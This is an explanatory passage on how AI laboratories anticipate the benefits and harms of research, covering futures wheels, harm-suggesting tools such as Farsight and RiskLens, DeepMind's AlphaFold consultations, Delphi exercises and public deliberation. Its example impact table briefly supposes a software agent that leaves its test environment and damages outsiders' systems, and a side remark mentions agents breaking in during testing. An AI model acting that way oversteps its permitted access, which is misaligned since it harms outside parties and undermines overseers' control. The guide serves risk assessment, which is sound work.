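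The SAEGE project sends scans to the European Commission's ethics advisers. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the project as supplying them with evidence and early alerts. The scan published in October (SAEGE, 2026) covers subjects including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life), technological sovereignty and rural development. Even subjects that seem unrelated to AI can help a laboratory fill in parts of the impact pathway that depend on other technologies and on social change. For example, a system that helps biologists plan experiments would be more dangerous if mirror life were becoming feasible, and a medical AI service may do most good in rural areas that have few doctors, if their internet connections can support it.

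A horizon scan identifies topics, but the team still has to work out who would benefit or be harmed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *an ethical lens for horizon scanning and foresight* reports, after a review with international experts, that no current approach lets decision-makers explore ethical implications in any depth. The council has some interest in finding such a gap because it is developing its own methods to fill it, but the criticism does apply to a list of 12 issues.

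### Working forwards and backwards

A team can also use the impact pathway to find entries for the list. To work forwards along it, they can use the Futures Wheel, one of the methods that Govers and colleagues tested. Participants write a development in the middle of a sheet, ask what would happen next, and write the answers in a ring around it. They repeat the question for each answer until there are three rings.

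Suppose the middle reads "many people use an agent that finds software flaws". An entry in the first ring might be that people report flaws much faster. In the next ring, the volunteers who maintain free software receive more reports than they can read. In the outer ring, they stop accepting reports from strangers and miss a warning about a serious flaw. Few people would have thought of that harm by asking directly what might go wrong with the agent.

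Under the usual rules, an effect goes in the first ring only if everyone agrees it is plausible. This keeps the sheet tidy but may exclude an effect that only one participant knows about. A team that wants a wide list should keep the rejected ideas on a separate sheet.

Backcasting means starting with an outcome and working out what must have happened just before it. If a hospital has cancelled a week of operations because attackers used the agent against it, the hospital was running flawed software, and either no fix existed or nobody had installed it. The attackers also had access to the agent, perhaps because the laboratory released it without checks or thieves copied the weights. Each of these conditions is a possible place to intervene. Backcasting suits extreme and distant outcomes, which three rings may never reach. But people can invent a path to nearly any outcome, so a complete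 path is a reason to list the outcome but little evidence of how probable it is.

Stories can also widen the list. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* reports a user study in which 79.1 per cent of the answers from people who had read no stories fell under privacy and well-being, while story readers' answers were spread more evenly over 17 types of harm. The more even spread suggests breadth, though the 17 types do not necessarily deserve equal attention.

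### Software that suggests harms

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that suggest entries for such lists. The main early ones are AHA!, BLIP and Farsight. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a description of how someone plans to use an AI system. It combines common kinds of AI misbehaviour with the people involved, and uses a language model to write short examples of the resulting harms. BLIP instead extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles and sorts them.

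Farsight runs inside the tool where someone is writing a prompt. It shows news reports about similar AI failures, and a language model generates a tree of possible uses, the people each use would affect, and harms to those people. The user can edit the tree, delete branches or add new ones. One participant saw that moderators might use a program for detecting toxic text, and that hate groups might use it to recruit members. The participant then added that moderators could receive death threats from people who felt censored.

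Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, one at a time. Each participant first had ten minutes to list the harms of an email summariser without help. Next they listed the harms of the toxicity detector with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version without the editable tree, or a written guide with questions from Microsoft and a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Then they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used each aid.

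| Aid | Change in harms listed without help | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | 1.21 |
| Farsight, lighter version | +3.00 | 1.27 |
| Written guide | −0.14 | not reported |

Twenty-eight participants also used another aid to list the possible harms of a mathematics tutor. With either version of Farsight, they recorded about four more harms than with the written guide (effect sizes 1.57 and 1.48), although the Farsight totals included harms that the software generated and the participants accepted. The effect size is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, and anything above 1 is very large by the usual standards.

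These are impressive gains for a 25-minute exercise. However, the participants did the last unaided task straight after it, so nobody knows whether the gains last. They also all worked for one company. The researchers tested whether each group's change in unaided harms differed from zero instead of comparing the groups with each other.

The harms' average ratings for likelihood and severity did not improve. Seven raters scored all 989 harms, with three raters for each, and did not know which aid a participant had used. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. One rater gave this the lowest score for both likelihood and severity, while the other two gave it threes and fours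 out of four. With so much disagreement, the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The disagreement is also a strong reason to keep listing separate from judging, since whether an entry survived an early cut would depend largely on who judged it.

Govers and colleagues studied teams, which is closer to how a laboratory would work. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a companion chatbot, the teams with AI listed 96 risks and 68 benefits, compared with 80 and 29 for the teams without it, and raters judged their entries to be more plausible. For a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, the teams with AI listed only slightly more, with 46 risks and 33 benefits compared with 42 and 27, and the quality differed little. AI seems to help less when the task requires specialist knowledge. But the ten workshops were divided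 among two systems and several methods, so one talkative group could have shifted these totals considerably.

Govers and colleagues also found that people thought of more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested shortcomings of the model itself, which is a drawback for anyone looking for distant effects. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, found other gaps by comparing harms suggested by language models with harms in news coverage of the same technologies. Problems of AI governance made up 7.19 per cent of the harms in the news but 0.77 per cent of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 produced none about AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous systems. Smaller models trained on news reports covered all these categories. The researchers asked for only one harm at a time, and GPT-4 is now a very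 old model, so the percentages don't describe current systems. A team can still use the method to sort its own software's suggestions into categories and see which are nearly empty.

Participants in the workshops preferred to develop their own ideas first and turn to the AI when they got stuck. One said that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions under time pressure. A sensible routine is for people to write alone, pool their ideas, and only then ask the AI what is missing, with enough time left to debate its answers.

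### Learning from recorded incidents

Farsight finds past failures by comparing the wording of a prompt with that of incident reports, and its warning symbol depends on how many reports are similar. The symbol is a poor guide for frontier research because a new capability may resemble nothing on record and so produce no warning. Participants also complained that some reports had little to do with their task.

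In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to improve how incidents are matched to products. They ask whether the lesson of an incident applies to another product, which depends on why the failure happened and whether the same conditions exist there. Their system describes 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products by eight features, including the type of technology, the setting and the intended users, and matches them on both these features and similarity of wording. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it found a case in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations, whereas matching by wording alone had found a dispute over an image generator's training data.

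GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the incident found by RiskLens to the one found by wording alone in 86.2 per cent of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also labelled the data used to train RiskLens, so both may reflect the same standard of relevance. A human check of 50 comparisons agreed with GPT-4o in 86 per cent of cases, which is reassuring, but the check was not independent because one of the researchers did it and another verified it. RiskLens kept its advantage on products that appeared after the training data ended, even though the share of autonomous agents among them had risen from 1 to 18 per cent.

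Tang and colleagues also had 21 people use RiskLens to assess a product. Participants rated their revised plans higher on every measure, and one said the incident reports had replaced a gut feeling with reasons. The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come simply from thinking about the problem for longer. It also didn't compare RiskLens with Farsight or AHA!. The most practical result may be what participants found missing, such as vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features to cover these.

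The question of transfer is useful to a laboratory even without the software. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to any project in which many agents work on possibly unsolvable tasks and could find a way to communicate, whatever the agents are for. But an incident database can only list harms that have already happened and that someone reported.

### Distant benefits

All three of the first programs look only for harms, but unaided teams seem to need at least as much help with benefits. In the chatbot workshops, teams without AI listed almost three times as many risks as benefits. Researchers' papers, by contrast, list plenty of benefits that are too vague to examine. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a claim that machine learning for robotics could revolutionise technology, and criticise authors for treating adoption of a method as a benefit in itself.

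A claimed benefit should meet the same standard as a harm. The entry should name who would benefit, by what mechanism, and what could prevent it. "AI will cure disease" names none of these. A better entry would be that people with drug-resistant infections could get new antibiotics sooner, because a model proposes molecules that chemists would not have tried. The obstacles are that clinical trials take years and new antibiotics earn companies little money. This claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and readers can also see from it that better funding for trials might help patients more than a better model would.

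A team can look for more distant benefits in the five areas that *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) identifies in the literature: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how people form beliefs and solve problems together) and values. AI could do both good and harm in each area.

| Area | A possible benefit | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Faster discovery of medicines and energy sources | Easier design of dangerous pathogens |
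| Cooperation | Translation and negotiation tools that help countries reach agreements | Automated military decisions that escalate a conflict by mistake |
| Power | Economic growth that reduces poverty | A small group that gains lasting control through its AI systems |
| Epistemics | Tools that help people reason about hard problems | Persuasion tools that split the public into groups with no shared facts |
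| Values | Help with moral reasoning before irreversible choices | AI systems with the wrong goals that take decisions out of human hands |

Clarke and Whittlestone found benefits harder to list than harms. They had particular trouble finding research on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and noted that uses of AI to improve cooperation had received little detailed study. A team that copies from the literature will therefore tend to list detailed harms beside vague benefits, and the harms may seem more probable just because they are described in more detail. The five areas are also very broad, so for each possibility the team still needs to identify who would benefit, how it would come about, and what could prevent it.

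### Six entries for the software agent

The team assessing the agent that repairs software can now write its six entries. All of them start with the same research result (a training method that rewards finding and repairing flaws) and the same capability (finding flaws as well as the best human specialists), but they differ after that.

| Benefit or harm, and to whom | Access | Use | Response of others | What could break the chain |
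|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit:** users of free software run safer programs | Free service for the volunteers who maintain it | They check each version before publishing it | Other projects adopt the same routine | Volunteers can't review so many findings |
| **Benefit:** patients face fewer cancelled operations | Makers of hospital equipment buy the service | They search old products for flaws | Hospitals schedule time to install repairs | The maker has closed, or the equipment can't be switched off |
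| **Benefit:** small charities and shops lose less money to fraud | Companies build the agent into cheap website software | It repairs their sites automatically | Insurers offer lower prices to those who use it | Criminals switch to deceiving staff |
| **Harm:** organisations with outdated software suffer break-ins | Criminals obtain the weights or get past the service's checks | They search popular programs for unknown flaws | Large firms install repairs in days, others in months | Maintainers find and repair the flaws first |
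| **Harm:** customers can't pay or travel after a faulty repair | Maintainers of a widely used component use the service | They accept a repair that passes its tests but fails in rare conditions | Thousands of companies install it within hours | Companies try the repair on a few machines first |
| **Harm:** outsiders' systems are damaged during testing | Only the laboratory has the agent | It leaves the test environment to look for answers | The victims notice before the laboratory does | Effective barriers, and monitoring with authority to stop the test |

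The team would have found the break-ins in a taxonomy of harms, under malicious use. Working forwards is more likely to turn up the faulty repair, since that harm begins with people trusting an agent that usually does well. Reading about past incidents could help the team anticipate the damage during testing. People outside the company can add entries that nobody on the team has thought of.

The table also shows that how quickly organisations install repairs affects several entries in different ways. Slow installation leaves hospitals exposed and gives criminals more time, but very fast installation spreads a faulty repair before anyone notices the fault. The team would have missed this conflict if it had listed the benefits and harms without their pathways.

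## Consulting outside experts and the public

Hospital technicians, software maintainers and criminal investigators could all add to a research team's list of possible benefits and harms while the project can still change. DeepMind's preparations for releasing AlphaFold are a well-known example of consulting outside experts, although the public record of them has large gaps.

### AlphaFold, 2020 to 2022

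A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists who know the shape can often work out what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the ethical questions arose in 2020, when DeepMind was preparing for CASP, an assessment held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have only recently discovered. The researchers realised that their system, AlphaFold, might do very well, and began to ask how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it could have, and how to share it responsibly. They lacked expertise in many of these areas, so they sought advice from more than 30 leading experts in biology, bioethics, human rights, biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens and toxins) and other fields.

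DeepMind began these discussions cautiously, worried about accidents, deliberate harm, and how AlphaFold might combine with other technologies. The experts persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make causing harm with proteins meaningfully easier, because so many practical barriers would remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes one such barrier, that someone still has to physically make and test any biological design. The experts added that future advances would need careful evaluation. Many argued strongly for free and widespread access because so many fields could use the predictions.

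Experimental biologists also explained how much they would depend on AlphaFold's confidence scores, which estimate how reliable each part of a prediction is. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-scoring predictions, but the experts convinced it to keep them and advised it on how to display them. A low score can be informative because it may indicate that a stretch of protein has no fixed shape.

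The third theme was fairness among scientists. Diseases such as Chagas and leishmaniasis mostly affect poor people and attract little research money, so a free tool might mainly help fields that were already well funded. The experts urged DeepMind to give neglected fields practical help.

DeepMind's internal review committee then endorsed a set of releases. The company published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. The database labels each part of a structure with a confidence level. DeepMind also partnered with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and with a British centre that develops enzymes to break down plastic.

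The decision about low-confidence predictions is the clearest evidence that the consultation mattered, because DeepMind describes what it was considering before it consulted the experts. It does not describe any earlier plan for access or partnerships, so it might have made the same decisions on those without the experts.

### Checking the AlphaFold judgement

DeepMind chose the experts and summarised their views itself. In its account, it does not name them, list the questions it asked, or say whether anyone disagreed. It writes that "many experts" argued for free access, so some may not have. If so, their reasons would be useful to the next laboratory facing this decision.

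DeepMind's differing explanations of how it handled viral proteins show why a fuller record would help. When the company expanded the database in July 2022, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that DeepMind had made adjustments after the risk assessment to be "careful" with viral proteins. According to TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*, a spokesperson later clarified that DeepMind had excluded viral proteins for technical reasons. Hassabis described a safeguard, whereas the spokesperson described a limitation of the software, and outsiders cannot tell whether the experts asked for the exclusion. Ewan Birney, the director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, also told reporters that he was comfortable with the balance of risks, but his institute was DeepMind's partner in the release.

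The judgement seems to have held so far. In September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse of AlphaFold. In May 2024 Griffin, Howard and colleagues wrote in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that they knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI model to design a more harmful pathogen or toxin. This evidence is fairly weak, since people who attempt such things hide them, and the reports come from the company that released the system. The benefits are easier to document. DeepMind counts more than 10,000 publications on infectious disease that refer to AlphaFold, though a paper can cite a tool without depending on it.

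However, the experts judged AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Griffin and colleagues stress that it cannot design new proteins, but acknowledge that the breakthrough behind it supported progress in protein design. Some later tools are more worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, in which the assessors rated 13 as a high concern and wanted a case-by-case follow-up for another 15. Even so, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 study by the US National Academies, found that biological AI models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease or spreads, according to a December 2025 post about the study.

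Combinations of tools are harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which draws on experts from the leading AI companies, warns that an AI agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that separate tests miss. For example, an agent could help someone without the usual training to operate specialised software. DeepMind had asked about combinations in 2020, but such general-purpose agents did not exist then. An assessment of AlphaFold on its own can therefore remain correct but become less useful. In Brey's terms, the experts DeepMind consulted assessed an artefact, while much of the later risk comes from what other people did with the underlying technology.

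### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including some drugs. Griffin and colleagues report that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis to national security. That figure covers all of AlphaFold's development, so the number who advised on AlphaFold 3 may be much smaller. Staff and outside experts also wrote an assessment of the likelihood and impact of possible risks and benefits.

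DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with existing structure prediction tools. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but DeepMind itself had made one of the leading tools freely available. If a company compares each version only with what people already have, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

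This time DeepMind withheld the code and let scientists use AlphaFold 3 through a website. The website offered a fixed list of small molecules, prohibited commercial use, and at first allowed ten requests a day. It also blocked a few viral proteins to test screening methods for more powerful models.

GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter to Nature complaining that nobody could properly test or build on AlphaFold 3, which the journal had published without its code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had told the editors that this would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University pointed out that researchers had learned how AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails by studying the system itself, which they could not do with AlphaFold 3 through a website.

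People also disagreed about why DeepMind had restricted access. Nature's editor-in-chief mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal considers in such decisions. But John Jumper, a senior scientist on the project, said the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told a Nature reporter that the company had to protect Isomorphic's ability to discover drugs commercially. In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024) argues that DeepMind would have stated a biosecurity reason if it had one. He contrasts the case with AlphaMissense, a 2023 model for studying genetic diseases. DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense but withheld parts of the model for safety, after an assessment that included one anonymous outside expert.

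Soon after the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights were available only to academics who requested them, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. AlQuraishi's group had meanwhile begun to reproduce the system independently.

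The letter's signatories changed this release more visibly than the 50 experts did. DeepMind says the experts advised on benefits and risks, but the dispute was about whether scientists could check the results and how much a sister company's profits should count. Even good advice on biosecurity could not settle those questions. A laboratory should therefore tell its advisers about its commercial reasons for restricting access, and consult some of the people the restrictions would affect.

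### From one company to a whole field

A company cannot bind other developers by consulting experts about its own model. Protein designers tried to agree on common standards for their field. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit patterned on the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA research. Under the statement that followed in March 2024, researchers should review the safety and security of new models before releasing them and report on their research practices. According to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signatories also agree to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. More than 170 leaders of research teams have signed.

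GeekWire (2024) noted that the organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments and that DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories. In response, a DeepMind spokesperson pointed to the company's consultation on AlphaFold. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary assessment will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and developers often lack biosecurity expertise and have no standard way to evaluate the risk. It compares this with research on live Ebola virus, where nobody relies on scientists' promises alone.

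DeepMind's approach has since become more continuous and less open. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) sets out a programme to prevent misuse of their models, detect outbreaks early and help develop treatments. The programme relies on more than 15 partnerships formed over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The companies give trusted partners access to their latest systems. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) notes that the companies name only a handful of the partners. Helen King, a DeepMind vice president, told Axios that the company's models had not reached the level of biological capability at which it would refuse to launch them without adequate safeguards.

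Hassabis told reporters in 2022 that future systems might be too risky to publish in full. In a long partnership, unlike a single round of interviews, experts can revise their advice as the models change. But a partner who values early access may hesitate to criticise the company that grants it. A laboratory can reduce this problem by also consulting people who receive only a fee from it.

### Running an expert consultation

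The team with the software agent can begin by deciding what it wants to learn and what it could still change. It would learn more by asking a hospital technician what happens in the week after a manufacturer publishes a fix than by asking what they think of the project, which invites general remarks. The team should also write down its current plan, so that everyone can see later whether the consultation changed it.

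Participants should know the subject and disagree with each other. The team might want a volunteer who maintains free software, a hospital technician, an investigator of online crime and an insurer. Among security researchers, it could look for one who thinks such agents should be free to everyone and one who thinks nobody should build them. To find critics, the team can ask each expert to name someone whose opinion on this question they respect but don't share. Someone outside the project should make the final choice, because a project leader will be tempted to pick people who are likely to agree.

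The team needs two separate confidentiality agreements with the experts. In the first, the experts agree to keep the company's unreleased results secret, since a description of the agent could help attackers or competitors. In the second, the team agrees not to attribute remarks to individuals, so that experts can speak freely without their employers reading what each of them said. The team can still publish a summary of the remarks and, with their consent, the participants' names. It should not ask experts to stay silent about the risks indefinitely. The first agreement could let them publish their own assessment after a fixed date, without technical details that would help an attacker.

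As with the team's own list, experts should answer alone before they meet, so that the first speakers don't set the direction for everyone. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, give this as the reason two older methods, Delphi and the nominal group technique, begin with private answers, which people using the nominal group technique then meet to discuss. The paper also cites evidence that speaking time in groups varies greatly with status and gender. A chair can reduce this imbalance by letting everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, and written discussion under aliases also hides people's status.

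### A Delphi exercise step by step

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in a 1963 paper. Participants never need to meet. A facilitator collects their answers privately, sends back an anonymous summary that includes their reasons, and invites them to revise their answers.

Suppose the team wants to know how long hospitals would remain exposed after someone finds a flaw. It asks seven experts, "After a manufacturer publishes a repair for a serious flaw, how many days pass before half of the hospitals using the product have installed the repair?" Their answers might change as follows (the numbers are invented):

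| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| D | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| F | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| G | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| **Median** | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| **Quartiles** | 30 and 90 | 60 and 120 | 75 and 120 |

The facilitator would proceed like this:

1. Collect a number and a short reason from each expert. The median, or middle answer, is 45 days. The average is 65, because the single answer of 180 pulls it up, so the median describes the group better.
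2. Return the median, the quartiles (which mark off roughly the middle half of the answers) and the reasons, without names. Expert A was thinking of office computers. Expert G was thinking of scanners and infusion pumps, which a hospital can't update until the manufacturer has approved the repair for that device.
3. Clarify the question, which now covers only equipment used to treat patients, and ask again. Six experts raise their estimates, and the median doubles to 90 days.
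4. Return the new summary. In the third round A, B and C move closer to the median, but nobody offers a new reason.
5. Stop, and record the result together with the unresolved disagreement.

The second round was valuable because the experts found out they had been answering different questions. The third made the group look more certain without adding any information, and the three experts who changed their answers may have done so only because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with the rest. The team would do better to report the wider range from the second round. Even an anonymous Delphi exercise can produce agreement through social pressure, so agreement alone is poor evidence of accuracy. Forecasting panels use similar rounds to estimate probabilities, and they face further difficulties when the event is far off.

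G never changed their estimate. The report should give that estimate and G's reasoning beside the median, in words G has approved, and name evidence that would help settle the disagreement, such as maintenance records from a few hospitals. If G is right, hospitals stay exposed for twice as long as the median estimate, and the team may want to tell them about flaws well before it tells anyone else.

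Finally, the team should report back to the participants. It can state which recommendations it accepted, what it changed, and why it rejected the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes this kind of reporting in a grading scheme for public participation. One way to earn the second-highest grade is to consult the public and explain how the comments were handled. The highest grade also requires risk communication, public education and a way to complain.

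### Consulting the wider public

Most people affected by a technology lack the kinds of expertise a laboratory would think to consult. In constructive technology assessment, assessors bring developers together with users, regulators and critics while the design can still change. For example, a hospital technician might ask for a way to undo the agent's repairs with one command. The developers would build it and then show it to the same people again.

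Designing by Debate, which Floridi and Strait include in their review, organises similar exchanges into a repeatable cycle. The team first surveys earlier attempts to solve the problem, including failures. It then holds debates with people whom the technology may affect, turns what it hears into design requirements with tests for each, and publishes the results for public comment. The third stage is the most useful to copy because a complaint that is only noted is easily forgotten. If people complain that they would lose control of their computers, for example, the team can require that any user be able to reverse a repair within a minute, and test whether the system meets that requirement.

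Both methods work best when there is something to show people. For capabilities that don't exist yet, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (*Particip-AI*, 2024) developed a survey in which lay people imagine uses and consequences themselves. They recruited 300 US adults through an online platform, in equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands, and 295 responded. Half the questions about possible uses concerned "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time. The rest concerned "Tech-X 10", a version five to ten years in the future with expert knowledge, creative problem-solving and internet access.

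Participants listed tasks for each version and chose the one they thought AI would change most. They then answered questions about that task, rated how large each effect would be, and decided whether anyone should develop it. They took a median of about 25 minutes.

| Question about the chosen use | Most common kind of answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| What benefits would it bring? | Freeing people's time and effort for better things | 52.5% |
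| What harm could come from misuse or side effects? | Social and psychological harm, such as manipulation | 35.3% |
| What harm if the AI performed badly? | Economic losses | 33.6% |
| What harm if nobody developed it? | Wasted time and limits on human potential | 32.9% |
| What benefit if nobody developed it? | Human growth, such as learning skills and relying on each other | 43.4% |

About 86 per cent of respondents thought Tech-X should exist, and 85 per cent thought Tech-X 10 should. When asked about a use they had picked themselves, 83 per cent favoured developing it. Because respondents picked the use, this figure doesn't measure support for AI projects in general. Opposition was highest for uses connected with work, at 28.1 per cent.

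Participants' views on how bad it would be to go without a use predicted their decisions better than their views on how good the use would be. When Mun and colleagues weighted the decisions by confidence, the coefficients were 0.41 and 0.17 respectively, each with a standard error of 0.06. Developers rarely ask what people would do without the AI, but someone who expects to hire a translator, learn the language or ask a neighbour may see little loss if it is never developed.

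### What lay participants add

Mun and colleagues compared their participants' answers with harms that experts had listed. The participants raised some harms that the experts had omitted or described in less detail, including distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One participant worried that a failed medical AI would reduce trust in doctors. An engineer assessing the same system would probably record only the wrong diagnosis, but patients who stop trusting their doctors may also avoid treatment for unrelated illnesses.

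Participants also cared about what people lose when a machine does a task well, such as learning skills, depending on each other, and having a reason to go out and talk to somebody. These losses are easy to overlook when listing ways a system could fail. Participants also wanted different benefits from those companies concentrate on. Many proposed help with everyday life. Of the uses they suggested for the future version, 8.7 per cent addressed social problems such as climate change, compared with 0.3 per cent for the present version.

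Experts paid more attention than lay people did to environmental harm and to the workers who label data for AI systems. Lay people have little chance to see either. A team therefore has good reason to consult both groups and to keep their lists separate until each is complete.

The results have several limitations. All the participants were in the United States and used an online survey platform. GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the written answers into categories, and its agreement with human coders ranged from moderate to very good, depending on the question. The wording probably affected the answers too. The survey described Tech-X 10 as able to follow any instruction, which steers people away from the idea that it might act against its instructions. Even so, 5.8 per cent of the answers about misuse and side effects mentioned human extinction.

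### Public deliberation in 2025 and 2026

Surveys record what people think when they have had little time to consider a question. In a deliberative poll, organisers invite a broadly representative sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and survey them before and after. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) lists several recent polls on AI in public services and in schools, along with an April 2025 Stanford analysis of a forum run by Meta. Deliberative polls can reach people who would never answer a call for comments, but each question takes participants many hours, so a laboratory that makes important choices every month could not hold a poll for each choice.

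In 2026, Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cheaper alternative, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. The company had said four years earlier that it would explore "participatory ethics at greater scale". In the main experiment, 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

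Most people preferred taking part themselves to sending an agent, and preferred sending an agent to using the single system. Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and taking part, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. But the people who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents that played other members of the public, so the experiment did not measure how representation by an agent compares with a real discussion among citizens.

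The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those using Mistral Large had the least. So a person who can afford a better model, or who knows how to instruct it, might gain an advantage over someone with equally good reasons. Earlier, the researchers had asked agents to draft written policies, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Real citizens would be unlikely to settle the governance of AI so easily. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human input without replacing it.

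### Limits of consultation

Secrecy is the hardest problem in consulting people about frontier research. They cannot judge a capability they aren't allowed to know about, and a company may have a good reason to hide it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could consider private information on people's behalf, but people would then have to trust an agent, perhaps one supplied by the same company, to use facts they could not see. For dangerous capabilities, it seems better to let a few independent experts see everything and to ask the public about the values at stake, such as how much delay they would accept for more testing.

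Participants also differ in how much they know, and whoever writes the briefing material has great influence over those who know nothing else about the subject. Critics from different sides can check that material before anyone uses it. Consulting more people doesn't remove the difficulty, because diverse groups gain less from their diversity as problems become larger and more complex, according to research that Anthis and colleagues review. Similarly, experts who have all read the same reports may make the same errors, even if they answer privately and can't copy each other.

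Some consultation merely lends respectability to a decision already made. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to what citizens tell them about AI. It also cites a study of online deliberation in which over 80 per cent of participants felt "more heard" than in an ordinary chat. A company could make participants feel heard, or earn high ratings for fairness, without changing anything in response to what they said.

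Outsiders can more easily tell whether a consultation affected a company's decisions if the company publishes its earlier plan and explains each change. DeepMind's decision to keep the low-confidence predictions meets this standard. The role of experts in the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 remains unclear because the company published neither an earlier plan nor the experts' advice on access. Even a published plan can mislead if a company includes a few bad ideas for the experts to remove. That would be harder with an independent chair who has seen the internal discussions and can publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

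## Building scenarios and testing them in exercises

By this stage a research team has dozens of possible benefits and harms, and several disagreements among the people it consulted. Scenarios help the team see how these fit together. A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go, used to examine consequences rather than to predict them. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) distinguishes prediction, which works for systems people understand well enough to expect one likely outcome, from foresight, in which people explore several outcomes and ask which would be desirable.

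### When a scenario is more useful than a number

A probability is of little use if people disagree about which event it refers to. In a 2023 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound similar, but the second also depends on whether employers adopt the machines. Anyone who writes a scenario has to specify who buys the machines, what they buy them for, and what happens to the people who used to do the work.

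Scenarios also help when effects interact. For example, changing how quickly organisations install the software agent's repairs can reduce one harm but increase another, which a separate probability for each harm would not show. Numerical estimates also work badly when values may shift, because an estimate of how many people will object to a technology usually assumes that they will object to the same things as today.

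Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND add that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which nobody has prepared. Defence planners already do this for attacks they consider unlikely. The advice makes sense when preparation is cheap, but when it is expensive a team still needs at least a rough probability, or it may spend its budget on whichever scenario is most memorable.

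### Technologies that change moral standards

A technology may change the standards by which people judge it, which *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) calls techno-moral change. Assessors, however, usually judge a future technology by present standards. Swierstra distinguishes a technology's hard impacts, such as an exploding reactor, from its soft impacts on people's relationships, norms and aspirations. Hard impacts can be measured and traced to a cause, and nearly everyone agrees that they are harmful. Soft impacts get much less attention, partly because people disagree about whether they are harms.

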